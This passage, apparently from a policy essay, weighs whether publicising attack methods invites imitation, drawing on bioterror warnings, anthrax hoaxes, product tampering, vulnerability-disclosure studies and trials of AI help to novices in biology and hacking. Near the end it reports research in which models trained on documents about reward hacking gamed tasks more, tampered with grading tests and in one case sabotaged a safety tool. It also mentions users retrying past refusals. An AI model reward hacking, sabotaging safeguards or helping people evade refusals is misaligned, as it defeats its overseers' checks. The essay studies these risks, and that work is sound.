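Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, concludes from this history that alarm about bioterrorism is dangerous in itself. He argues that terrorists learn from repeated official predictions why biological weapons would be useful to them. If a terrorist group eventually succeeds in using one, he would blame much of that success on American scaremongering.

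Leitenberg's argument depends on the claim that officials exaggerated the threat. In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, he distinguishes a vulnerability assessment, which estimates the damage an attack would cause, from a threat assessment, which evaluates whether anyone is able and willing to carry it out. In 2008, for example, a Homeland Security official illustrated the "current biological threat environment" with a model of an attack on Providence, Rhode Island. The model showed that the city was vulnerable but contained no evidence that any group could attack it.

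Exercises for policymakers could mislead in the same way. The Carnegie Endowment, summarising Leitenberg's earlier work, notes that a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, when the historical average was three.

The reply is that governments don't prepare for dangers that the public and legislators have never heard of. Cohen said in Frontline's *William S. Cohen* that the biological threat was "very real" to both soldiers and civilians and would grow as technical information spread. Warnings like his helped produce action. The smallpox exercise influenced Vice President Dick Cheney, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 the government authorised $57 billion for biological defence by early 2009. Leitenberg objects that much of the money would have done more good against ordinary disease, such as the influenza that killed an average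 of 36,000 Americans a year. But his objection is about how the government spent the money, not whether it took public concern to raise it.

Leitenberg says that American warnings "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's programme, which goes further than the message supports. His own evidence also suggests that the effect on terrorists was limited. Officials talked about bioterrorism far more after 2001 than before, but by 2009 he had found no sign that al-Qaeda had resumed its work or that any other international terrorist group had started a programme. Military pressure on al-Qaeda could explain part of this, and some efforts may have remained secret. Still, if warnings strongly attracted terrorists, several years of frequent warnings would probably have produced more interest than Leitenberg found.

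His argument is more persuasive as a criticism of what officials said than of their decision to speak. A legislator deciding whether to fund vaccines or hospital laboratories needs to know how much harm an attack could do and what would reduce it. Telling the public that the weapon is easy to make adds little to the case for funding, especially if the claim is untrue, and it was this claim that Zawahiri found encouraging.

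### The anthrax hoaxes

Many more people responded to the publicity about anthrax by pretending to possess it. CDC's *Bioterrorism Alleging Use of Anthrax and Interim Guidelines for Management* describes seven threats between October 30 and December 23, 1998, all of them hoaxes. Three were letters to health clinics in different states on the same day, and one person may well have sent them all. *Anthrax! Scary, Costly, Real* (Baum and Hodgson, 1999) reports that the FBI examined more than 20 anthrax threats in the last three months of 1998. More followed in early 1999, and those were hoaxes too.

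These threats would be hard to attribute to Cohen's broadcast. The first of the seven came nearly a year later, and by then the hoaxers could have heard about anthrax from many other sources. Once the hoaxes began, news of one could also have inspired the next.

The hoaxes caused disruption. In Indiana, officials detained 31 people for about three hours, had them shower in a temporary shelter, and sent them to hospital for antibiotics. But the authorities quickly learned to respond less drastically. Of the four threats in the Los Angeles area that December, the first led to decontamination and antibiotics for 28 people. When a caller threatened a federal building with at least 1,200 people inside, officials sent them home to shower and await the test results. They judged the fourth threat not credible enough for anyone to need treatment. CDC then issued guidance so that other cities could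 respond in proportion to the risk.

The scare of late 2001 was much larger and followed a real attack. Letters containing anthrax infected 22 people, five of whom died. By October 21, when only one person had died, there had been at least 2,300 false alarms and hoaxes, according to Fox News' *Anthrax on the Hill* (2001). An official on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer said several thousand reports had arrived in one week and that investigators had to treat them all as serious.

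Most of these reports were probably honest mistakes, such as a postal worker finding spilled powder and calling the police. Over the following months, federal prosecutors charged about 40 people with anthrax hoaxes or threats. Even if nine hoaxers went uncharged for each one charged, there would have been only about 400, equivalent to less than a fifth of the number of reports in those first few weeks.

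The charges suggest that many of the accused had private motives. One man allegedly sent powder to a former girlfriend, while another threatened to bring anthrax to a government office because it had not settled his disability payments. Others said they were joking. Some of these people might have sent an ordinary abusive letter if anthrax had not been in the news, which would make their hoaxes a case of method substitution. But publicity made the hoax more damaging as well as more attractive. In one case, an envelope of harmless powder that staff might have thrown away before the scare led to an evacuation that cost a shop more than $1 million in revenue.

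Nobody is known to have copied the attack itself successfully. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who had spent 20 years working with anthrax, as the person responsible. He died before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, the attack required training and access that almost nobody following the news had.

### Tylenol and the tampering reports

Poisoning a product on a shop shelf takes much less skill. In 1982 someone killed seven people in the Chicago area by poisoning capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, and the police never solved the murders. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence* reports more than 270 incidents of product tampering in the following month, ranging from contaminated medicine to pins in Halloween sweets.

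The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and much of the food supply in the United States, began to compile tampering figures in 1984. *Product Tampering*, a set of encyclopedia entries, describes how the number of reports followed the news:

| Publicity | Reports in a month |
|---|---|
| Before a widely publicised case in early 1984 | 20 |
| The month after pins and needles turned up in Girl Scout cookies | 200 |
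| Once the press coverage died down | 10 |
| After another fatal Tylenol poisoning in February 1986 | 326 |
| The next month, after a scare about glass in baby food | 456 |

Reports then fell to their lowest level in 1987 and 1988, when no incident received much publicity.

Most of these complaints turned out to be unfounded, so the increase is weaker evidence of copycat crime than it appears. Publicity makes people examine packages more carefully and report defects that they would normally ignore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shoppers open 100 million packages a month and that one in a million has an innocent fault, such as a torn seal. If shoppers usually report ten of these 100 faults to the FDA, and a scare leads them to report all 100, reports increase tenfold, as they did in 1984, without any additional offenders.

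The baby-food scare shows how large this effect can be. David Lance, a security manager at Heinz, wrote in an FBI bulletin (1988) that there had been more than 600 reports of glass in one large producer's baby food. The FDA examined more than 50,000 jars and found no evidence of a manufacturing problem. According to Lance, many of the complaints were false claims by people who wanted money. The publicity therefore encouraged some dishonesty, though not necessarily any tampering in shops. The FDA was involved in nearly 1,700 cases of tampering or hoaxes in 1986, and the FBI investigated just over 300 of them for criminal conduct.

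Lance also believed that sensational coverage of a threat nearly always led to more threats, and he advised investigators to avoid media attention until they knew the facts. His industry had an obvious interest in less coverage. But the 1993 Pepsi scare supports his view that a report can prompt imitation, even if the original event never happened. A false claim that someone had found syringes in Pepsi cans led to both false reports and copycat cases.

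Some of the imitation after the Tylenol murders was deadly. By April 1988, poisoned food and medicines had killed five more people after the original seven. Two of the five died in Washington State in 1986. Stella Nickell murdered her husband with poisoned painkillers and made it look like random tampering, and a woman with no connection to him died after taking capsules from another contaminated bottle. Nickell may have wanted to kill her husband whether or not she had heard of the Tylenol murders. But even if they influenced only her choice of method, that method also killed a stranger.

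Publicity also brought a defence within weeks, with the FDA issuing new packaging rules before the end of 1982. *Tamper Evident Packaging* (Rosette, 1992) describes the resulting requirement for over-the-counter drugs to have packaging that shows signs of tampering. Tylenol returned to shops after about two months with a glued box, a plastic seal around the cap and a foil seal beneath it. Congress passed a law against tampering in 1983.

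The new packaging made tampering easier to notice but not impossible. HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) reports that the manufacturer replaced its Tylenol capsules with solid tablets in 1986, after a copycat poisoning killed a woman in Westchester County, New York. Tampering with other medicines killed more people in the early 1990s. These cases cannot show how many murders the seals prevented.

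Officials had to publicize the original murders, despite the risk of encouraging imitators, because more poisoned bottles might have been in people's homes. Investigators did recover two unopened ones. A warning about a hypothetical attack is less urgent, so the publisher has time to consider whether and how to issue it.

### The milk-supply paper

In 2005 the US government tried to stop a scientific journal from publishing such a warning. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had modeled mathematically what would happen if terrorists put a toxin into the American milk supply. They concluded that an attack could poison several hundred thousand people if the attackers obtained enough of the toxin and nobody detected it in time. They also argued that testing milk during processing could remove the threat for less than a cent per gallon.

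After the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted the paper, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, called it a "road map for terrorists" and asked the academy not to publish it. The academy delayed publication and met government officials to discuss their concerns.

The National Academy of Sciences published the paper at the end of June, with an editorial by its president, Bruce Alberts. He argued that the important facts were already public and easy to find online, so terrorists would gain little, while the analysis could help the government and the food industry defend the milk supply. Wein had already described the danger in a *New York Times* article in May, so withholding the paper could not have kept the general idea secret.

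Alberts's argument concerns whether attackers would have found the information without the paper. It answers only part of Simonson's objection, because a mathematical model that combines scattered public facts can still save an attacker work. The same analysis made the paper useful to defenders, because it identified where in the supply chain a test would help most. The dispute then brought the paper more publicity than a mathematical study of milk processing would normally receive.

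No attack of the kind Wein and Liu described has come to light in the 21 years since they published their paper. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, because such an attack was always unlikely. If the chance had been one in 1,000 each year and the paper had tripled it, the probability of seeing no attack over that period would have fallen only from 98% to 94%. The benefit of publication is also hard to measure, because food companies have good reason to keep their security measures confidential.

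### Cheap imitations and difficult attacks

Almost anybody could have attempted the imitations that quickly followed these scares. Making a false anthrax threat took an envelope or a telephone, and tampering with a product took access to a shop. Al-Qaeda had money, a refuge and committed members, but it made little progress towards a biological weapon in more than two years. Similarly, nearly all the known imitators of *The Doomsday Flight* made threats without planting a bomb on a plane.

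There are possible explanations other than lack of skill. Most hoaxers probably wanted to frighten someone or settle a grievance, and might not have used real anthrax even if they had it. The invasion of Afghanistan ended al-Qaeda's work early, so nobody knows what the group would have achieved with another five years and a better specialist.

Imitations that take little effort are also much easier to observe. A hoaxer has to tell somebody about the threat, whereas a group developing a weapon tries to keep its work secret. Zawahiri's message came to light only because of a war and a journalist's purchase of two second-hand computers. Other groups may have read similar warnings and abandoned their plans early without leaving any record. Publicity could therefore have inspired a larger number of difficult projects than the known cases suggest, even if none succeeded.

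There are also very few cases. Aum and al-Qaeda are the two best-known groups that tried to develop biological weapons for mass killing, and both failed. But if such projects had an even chance of success, two would both fail a quarter of the time. There is better evidence that publicity about an easy method attracts imitators, because it comes from several separate scares, although false alarms inflate the counts. For difficult attacks, the cases show that a warning can lead a capable group to try, but they are too few to establish how often this happens or how often the group would fail. They also date from a time when an attacker without the necessary skills had to recruit someone who had them. AI could loosen that constraint, and trials of AI help for novices are designed to test whether it does.

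## Software flaws: what happens after attack details are published

The effects of publishing attack details are easier to study in computer security than in terrorism, because sensors log attempted break-ins, public databases give the date when each flaw became known, and scans show how quickly organisations fix it. Researchers can therefore measure what attackers and defenders do after a publication, often across thousands of flaws.

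A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, for example to run commands on someone else's computer. Exploit code is a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The vendor, the company or project that makes the software, fixes the flaw by releasing a patch, which protects only the users who install it. People who discover a vulnerability can tell the public immediately (full disclosure) or only after giving the vendor time to prepare a patch (coordinated disclosure). A zero-day attack uses a flaw before the public knows about it.

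### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to find out how often attackers discover flaws on their own. They took malicious files that Symantec had linked to publicly known flaws and searched the computers' download histories for the date each file first appeared. If a file appeared before the linked flaw became public, someone was already using that flaw.

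A study of 11 million computers found 18 software flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Nobody had previously connected 11 of them to these "zero-day" attacks, which had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Attackers therefore didn't need a publication to find these flaws, but they used most of them sparingly, as 15 of the 18 affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

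Bilge and Dumitras found that the number of attacks rose by a factor of between two and 100,000 after disclosure, depending on the flaw. Some of this increase is probably due to a change in what they measured. Before disclosure they counted downloads of malicious files, and afterwards they counted detections by antivirus software, which recognises an attack much more easily once someone has studied it. Attackers who had kept a flaw secret also had less reason to hold back once it was public. The size of the increase is therefore unreliable, but new attackers do seem to have started using the flaws. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaged copies of the same files could explain the growth in malicious files, and think that criminals reused exploits that had already worked.

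An earlier study compared flaws that became public with a group that was still secret. Researchers recorded attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, during nine weeks spread over late 2002 and 2003. They matched the attacks to 328 randomly chosen flaws. Publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. A patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. When the vendor revealed a secret flaw by releasing a patch for it, attacks rose by 0.25 a day, about a third of the increase from publication without a patch.

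Attackers also seemed to learn from patches. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was released at the same time, compared with 40 days when it was not. But only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and the estimated effect of publication was smaller in a regression with more controls. Also, honeypots count attempts, many of which would fail against a patched computer.

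### Full and coordinated disclosure

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared the two forms of disclosure using 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms in 2006 and 2007. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. The total number of attacks was about the same under both forms, because attacks that started sooner also ended sooner. In LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra explain that attackers abandon a flaw when it stops working. They infer that full disclosure also led defenders to act sooner.

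The same number of attacks can do more damage if they arrive earlier, when fewer targets are protected. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 attacks follow either form of disclosure. If they arrive while 60% of targets are unprotected, 600 succeed, but if they arrive a month later, when 40% are unprotected, 400 succeed. Full disclosure would do no additional damage in this example only if it made users install the patch a month sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham found that attackers and defenders both act faster after full disclosure, but their data don't show which side gains more.

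They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many other flaws. Attackers may choose periods when security staff are busy. This is a reason for more caution in 2026, when AI has helped produce far more reports than maintainers can handle.

Supporters of full disclosure argue that vendors need public pressure, and there is some evidence for this. Research from 2005 on vendors' patching records found that they released patches earlier when disclosure came early. But announcing that a flaw exists may create that pressure without giving attackers a working tool. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a study of nearly 500 organisations, found that when exploit code came out before the patch, attacks started an average of 98 days earlier, yet organisations didn't fix the flaw any sooner. Security companies, which tend to work faster when disclosure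 is coordinated, were also slower to produce the signatures that detect attacks.

Data on flaws from 2023 don't show the same clear link. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, the security company Mandiant examined 138 flaws that attackers had exploited and found no consistent relationship between the release of exploit code and the timing of attacks. Attacks on 97 of them started before a patch existed, so many attackers probably had their own code. That leaves only 41 flaws for studying what happens after a patch, too few to rule out a considerable effect. Cyentia's much larger sample is better evidence on the average flaw, although people who publish code early may choose flaws that attackers would have exploited quickly anyway.

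### How well exploit code predicts attacks

Organisations can't fix every flaw at once, so many use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, which draws on information about 192,035 published flaws and six and a half years of attack records. Attackers had used only 6.4% of the flaws. Published exploit code contributed more to the model's predictions than any other kind of information.

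Metasploit is a collection of ready-made exploits that security testers use. Of the flaws it covered at the start of December 2022, 60.5% came under attack in the next 30 days, compared with about 4% of all published flaws. But Metasploit covered only 15% of the flaws attacked in that period.

The type of code seems to matter. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites earlier research that found code in Exploit-DB, a large public archive, to be a poor indicator of real attacks. Such code may only show that a flaw exists, in which case the attacker would still have to make it reliable.

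Most published exploit code also appears to go unused. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 21,667 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026. About 4,100 of them (19%) already had public or functional exploit code. Flashpoint knew of attacks on 239 flaws in that period. Even if all 239 were new flaws with exploit code, they would account for only 6% of the 4,100.

A published exploit can predict attacks without causing them. People who write exploits for testers prefer flaws in widely used software, as attackers do, and they may write an exploit for a flaw because attackers are already using it. Published code also makes attacks more likely to be recorded, because sensors mostly recognise attacks that have a signature, and the code makes a signature easier to write. The figure of 15 therefore probably overstates how much publishing a working exploit increases the chance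 of attack.

The current EPSS model still uses exploit code. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes the version released in June 2026, which scores more than 318,000 flaws and is better at recognising published exploits that may signal a higher risk. Recognising them is getting harder. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws from 2025, and much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. The number of published exploits is therefore a worse measure of uplift than it used to be.

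### How quickly attacks start in 2025 and 2026

Mandiant's widely quoted figures on the time to exploit a flaw can't show how quickly publications lead to attacks, because they include attacks on flaws that nobody had announced. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, so a negative average means that many attacks began before a patch existed. The falling average also doesn't mean that zero-day attacks are multiplying. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, counted 100 flaws used in such attacks in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

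Measuring from the date of publication is more useful here. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) does this for flaws newly known to be exploited (884 in 2025 and 495 in the first half of 2026).

| First known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year after | 26% | 32% |
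| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The median fell from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Excluding flaws that attackers used by the day of publication, the share attacked within a month rose from 13% to 20%. Attackers who use AI to act on publications faster would produce this pattern. A rapid increase in the number of new flaws would also produce it, because more of the flaws available to attack would be recent. The number did increase rapidly in 2026, so we can't use the table to separate the two explanations.

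A patch itself reveals the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what was wrong. Landolt and colleagues report that attackers can now use AI to do this and build a working attack within hours.

Many organisations were already too slow to fix flaws. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies, in which the typical company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws each month. At that rate, half would still be open after four months. Cyentia found that organisations fixed half the flaws in Google and Microsoft software within about 22 days but took more than 900 days to fix half of those in SAP and Linux software.

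Even so, attackers haven't used most of the new flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly known to be under attack was 1.4% of the number newly published, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Of 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI tools, attackers had used 14 (1.3%), including one from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. That figure may rise because some of these flaws had been public for only a short time, but it suggests that AI-assisted discovery had not led to mass exploitation by mid-2026.

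In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) likewise attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to basic human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. But the strongest hacking models appeared later. Google says that the attacker in the 2026 case, who had an exploit apparently developed with AI, planned to use it on a wide scale, and that Google's discovery of the exploit may have prevented this.

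### Attacks that no patch can stop

The comparison with AI misuse is closest for hacking, because the flaws, the patches and many of the attackers are the same. It is much weaker for biological attacks and fraud. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that social weaknesses are harder to repair than software. This matters because in Mitra and Ransbotham's data, attacks began sooner after full disclosure but also ended sooner, so the total number was unchanged. If defenders have no effective countermeasure, publication can lead to earlier attacks without shortening the period in which they continue.

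Ransbotham and Mitra ask whether a scientist who finds a way to create a deadly disease should publish it. They point out that poorer or less sophisticated parts of society may bear more of the harm, and that defenders who are already overburdened gain less from disclosure. A software company can send the same patch to a rich bank and a small charity, but a new vaccine needs testing, manufacture and delivery, so many people might wait a long time for it.

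Software attacks also take far less effort and risk to attempt than physical ones. Someone with an exploit can try it on a million computers from home, and usually loses nothing when it fails. Someone who attempts a physical attack needs materials and a place to work, and may die or go to prison after one failure. An increase of several thousand per cent in attacks on a software flaw is therefore no basis for estimating how many people would attempt a biological attack after reading about one.

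These studies also provide little evidence about inspiration, because sensors count attacks, not people, and one person with an automated tool can cause a huge increase. The model in the honeypot study assumes a fixed number of attackers, with publication raising the share who know about a flaw. Many attackers who exploit a newly published flaw would presumably have exploited another one otherwise, which is method substitution.

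Skilled criminals may not need published attack details. VulnCheck found that about a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Published code probably matters more to people who couldn't have written it. Most of them may already have been looking for computers to attack, but easy tools could have drawn some people into hacking for the first time. None of these data sets would show whether that happened.

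## Controlled experiments on people and language models

The most direct test of whether publicity leads to attacks would be to show an attack idea to a random half of a large group and count how many people in each half later tried it. No ethics board would allow this, and the result would probably be uninformative anyway. Righetti's starting rate for science graduates without a biology doctorate is 0.03 attempts per million people a year. At that rate, in a year-long trial with 100 million people in each half, there would be on average three attempts in the half not shown the idea and, if reading about it doubled the rate, six in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

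Researchers have instead measured how much AI tools help people with difficult technical work. They have also trained language models on descriptions of bad behaviour to see whether the models then behave worse.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction apart from safety training, and they had to work out which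 materials they needed.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the difference was not significant. But the interval includes both a large reduction in the success rate and an increase to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

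The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks, though not significantly on any. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this comparison leaves out participants who gave up.

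Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to explain in writing.

One interpretation is that novices lack practical skill, which AI can't easily supply. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice was also a cause. They examined participants' notebooks and AI conversations from a DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, which they then used. Only 29 people started their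 last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Those 29 may have been more able than the others, so good advice might not have helped everyone as much. But choosing the materials required no manual skill, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

### Other tasks and newer models

AI has helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices had not learned to use them well. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found non-experts almost five times as likely to write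 a feasible plan for recreating a virus if they had AI. Many people who can write such a plan would still fail to carry it out.

Newer models have improved the plans of trained biologists. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a virus. Those who used Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 errors serious enough to guarantee failure, compared with 6.6 for those who used an earlier model. Nobody produced a complete plan. *Claude Fable 5* reports that by June 2026 Anthropic thought its next model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

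The evidence for such judgements is thin. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, says that the human tests of a later model may have involved fewer than ten experts. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI may give dangerous abilities to experts first, so studying only novices could also miss a danger.

Success in a laboratory also doesn't translate directly into attacks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasts. Before they knew the results of Hong's trial, their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, five times the actual figure. They also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or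 did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate would roughly double, from 0.3% to 0.7%, if a repeat of the trial found that novices succeeded five times as often with AI (25%) as without it (5%). The risk may rise less than the success rate partly because the estimate includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using AI.

All these trials measure how much a tool helps people. The researchers gave both groups the same goal, so nobody had to think of an attack or decide to carry one out. The control groups could use the internet, which Anthropic describes as the most easily accessible alternative to AI. They could therefore read much of what scientists have published, so the trials measure what AI adds to that published work.

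A hacking trial by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, comes closest to measuring an effect on willingness. In the trial, 157 people attempted a series of exercises, and half of the participants had AI. Most differences were not significant. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. It helped novices most with the first few questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. If attackers respond similarly, AI could make their attempts more persistent as well as more successful. But the participants had volunteered for a legal exercise, and the newest models they used were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025.

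GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. A determined attacker might keep trying for much longer than eight weeks. But Hong's participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they could work openly.

### When ideas become the scarce ingredient

Al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons after American warnings, but it lacked the skill to make them. If AI supplies more of that skill, having the right idea may become the harder part, and omitting technical details from a publication would then protect people less.

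Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a group of 1,000 hostile people, 5% have thought of a certain method and 2%, independently, know how to carry it out. On average, one person would have both the idea and the know-how. An article that describes only the idea would double the share who have thought of it. A fuller article would also double the share who know how to do it. Now suppose that an AI model gives 20% of the group the know-how, whether or not anyone publishes the details.

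| People with both the idea and the know-how | No article | Idea only | Idea and details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| With AI | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Leaving out the details halves the number of people capable of an attack after publication, but only without AI. AI also makes publishing the bare idea more harmful, because it then adds ten capable people instead of one.

For this to happen, AI has to help with the practical work as well as the planning, and Hong's trial did not find a large effect on practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues give good reason to expect newer models to help more, but forecasters in Parry's survey still predicted that only 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat.

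Attackers also have to get past the models' safeguards. In the hacking trial, half of the people with AI encountered refusals, and many needed several more attempts to get an answer. Safeguards were a weaker barrier in the computer-based biology study, where 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that someone could misuse.

For publicity to make attempts more likely, some people must also have the intention and resources to attack but not have thought of the method. If most hostile people can't obtain materials, or aren't willing to spend months on a difficult project, a new idea will change little.

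The argument also assumes that AI is worse at choosing an attack than at explaining how to carry one out. Otherwise, a user could ask for the best method and wouldn't need an article that names it. Mythos Preview had this weakness. Experts who tested it for Anthropic found it good at producing ideas but poor at telling valuable ones from implausible ones. When biologists used it to plan a catastrophic attack, it sometimes developed their unworkable ideas without challenging them. A published expert opinion about which attack to fear would supply some of the missing judgement. If later models are better at judging ideas, attackers will depend less on publications for ideas as well as for details.

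Withholding details still protects people when the details are new. A language model can't repeat an unpublished discovery, although it might help someone make the same discovery independently. Leaving out technical steps is therefore more useful for original research than for a threat model compiled from textbooks and old papers.

### Training models on descriptions of misbehaviour

Publications about AI also end up in the text that developers use to train language models. Some threat models describe AI systems that deceive people or resist control, and training on these descriptions might make a language model more likely to behave that way. Researchers can test this effect directly, unlike the effect of publicity on human attackers, because they can train copies of a model on different texts.

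*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, published by Hu, Wright and colleagues in January 2025, reports an experiment by researchers at Anthropic on whether language models pick up a behaviour from documents that discuss it. Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing what the user wanted. The researchers generated one set of documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often does this, and another claiming that it never does. Neither set showed examples of the behaviour. Training on the first set raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. Another model in the series showed no increase after training on the first set, and the researchers didn't know why.

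Developers normally train a model further before release to make it helpful and harmless. Hu and colleagues found that realistic versions of this training removed almost all of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, but slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained. The experiment also used far more text than a few publications could supply. Most of the change occurred within the first 59 million tokens, or roughly 44 million words, the length of more than 4,000 reports of 10,000 words each.

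*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from scratch and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. For some models, about 1% of the training text consisted of added documents about AI systems in similar scenarios.

| Training text | Bad choices in scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
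| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI can affect models, because nobody wrote it for the experiment. But the filter removed about 9% of the training text, including news and fiction, so the result can't show how much threat models contributed. The additional documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, and only in the scenarios they covered.

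After later training, the model that had trained on additional descriptions of bad behaviour surprisingly made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct afterwards. The harmful effect persisted in some other versions, which received the documents near the end of their initial training. The models were much smaller than commercial ones. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

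Misbehaviour may be harder to remove once a model has practised it. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes another Anthropic experiment, in which a model that had learned to cheat went on to sabotage a safety tool. Standard training afterwards made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks. The model had learned how to cheat from documents, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only after it had actually cheated during training.

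Because of such results, some writers on AI safety want to keep certain threat models out of training data, particularly those that are new, hard to think of or especially severe. Authors could share them privately, but this would make it harder for researchers outside the major companies to work on defences. Developers could also filter them out. Tice and colleagues think filtering may be useful for detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. In their experiments, however, adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

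Filtering can also limit what a human attacker learns from a model. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which careful filtering left models with little knowledge of chosen technical subjects. An attacker couldn't use such a model to fill in details a publisher had left out.

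## Records of AI misuse before and after publicity

Records of real misuse concern people who chose to attack, while experiments have to rely on volunteers. If publicity prompts misuse, a kind of misuse might become more common soon after it makes the news, or an offender's messages might show where the idea came from. By late 2026, misuse had grown after publicity in several cases, but there were hardly any in which an offender named an article or report as the source of the idea.

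### Scenarios from 2018

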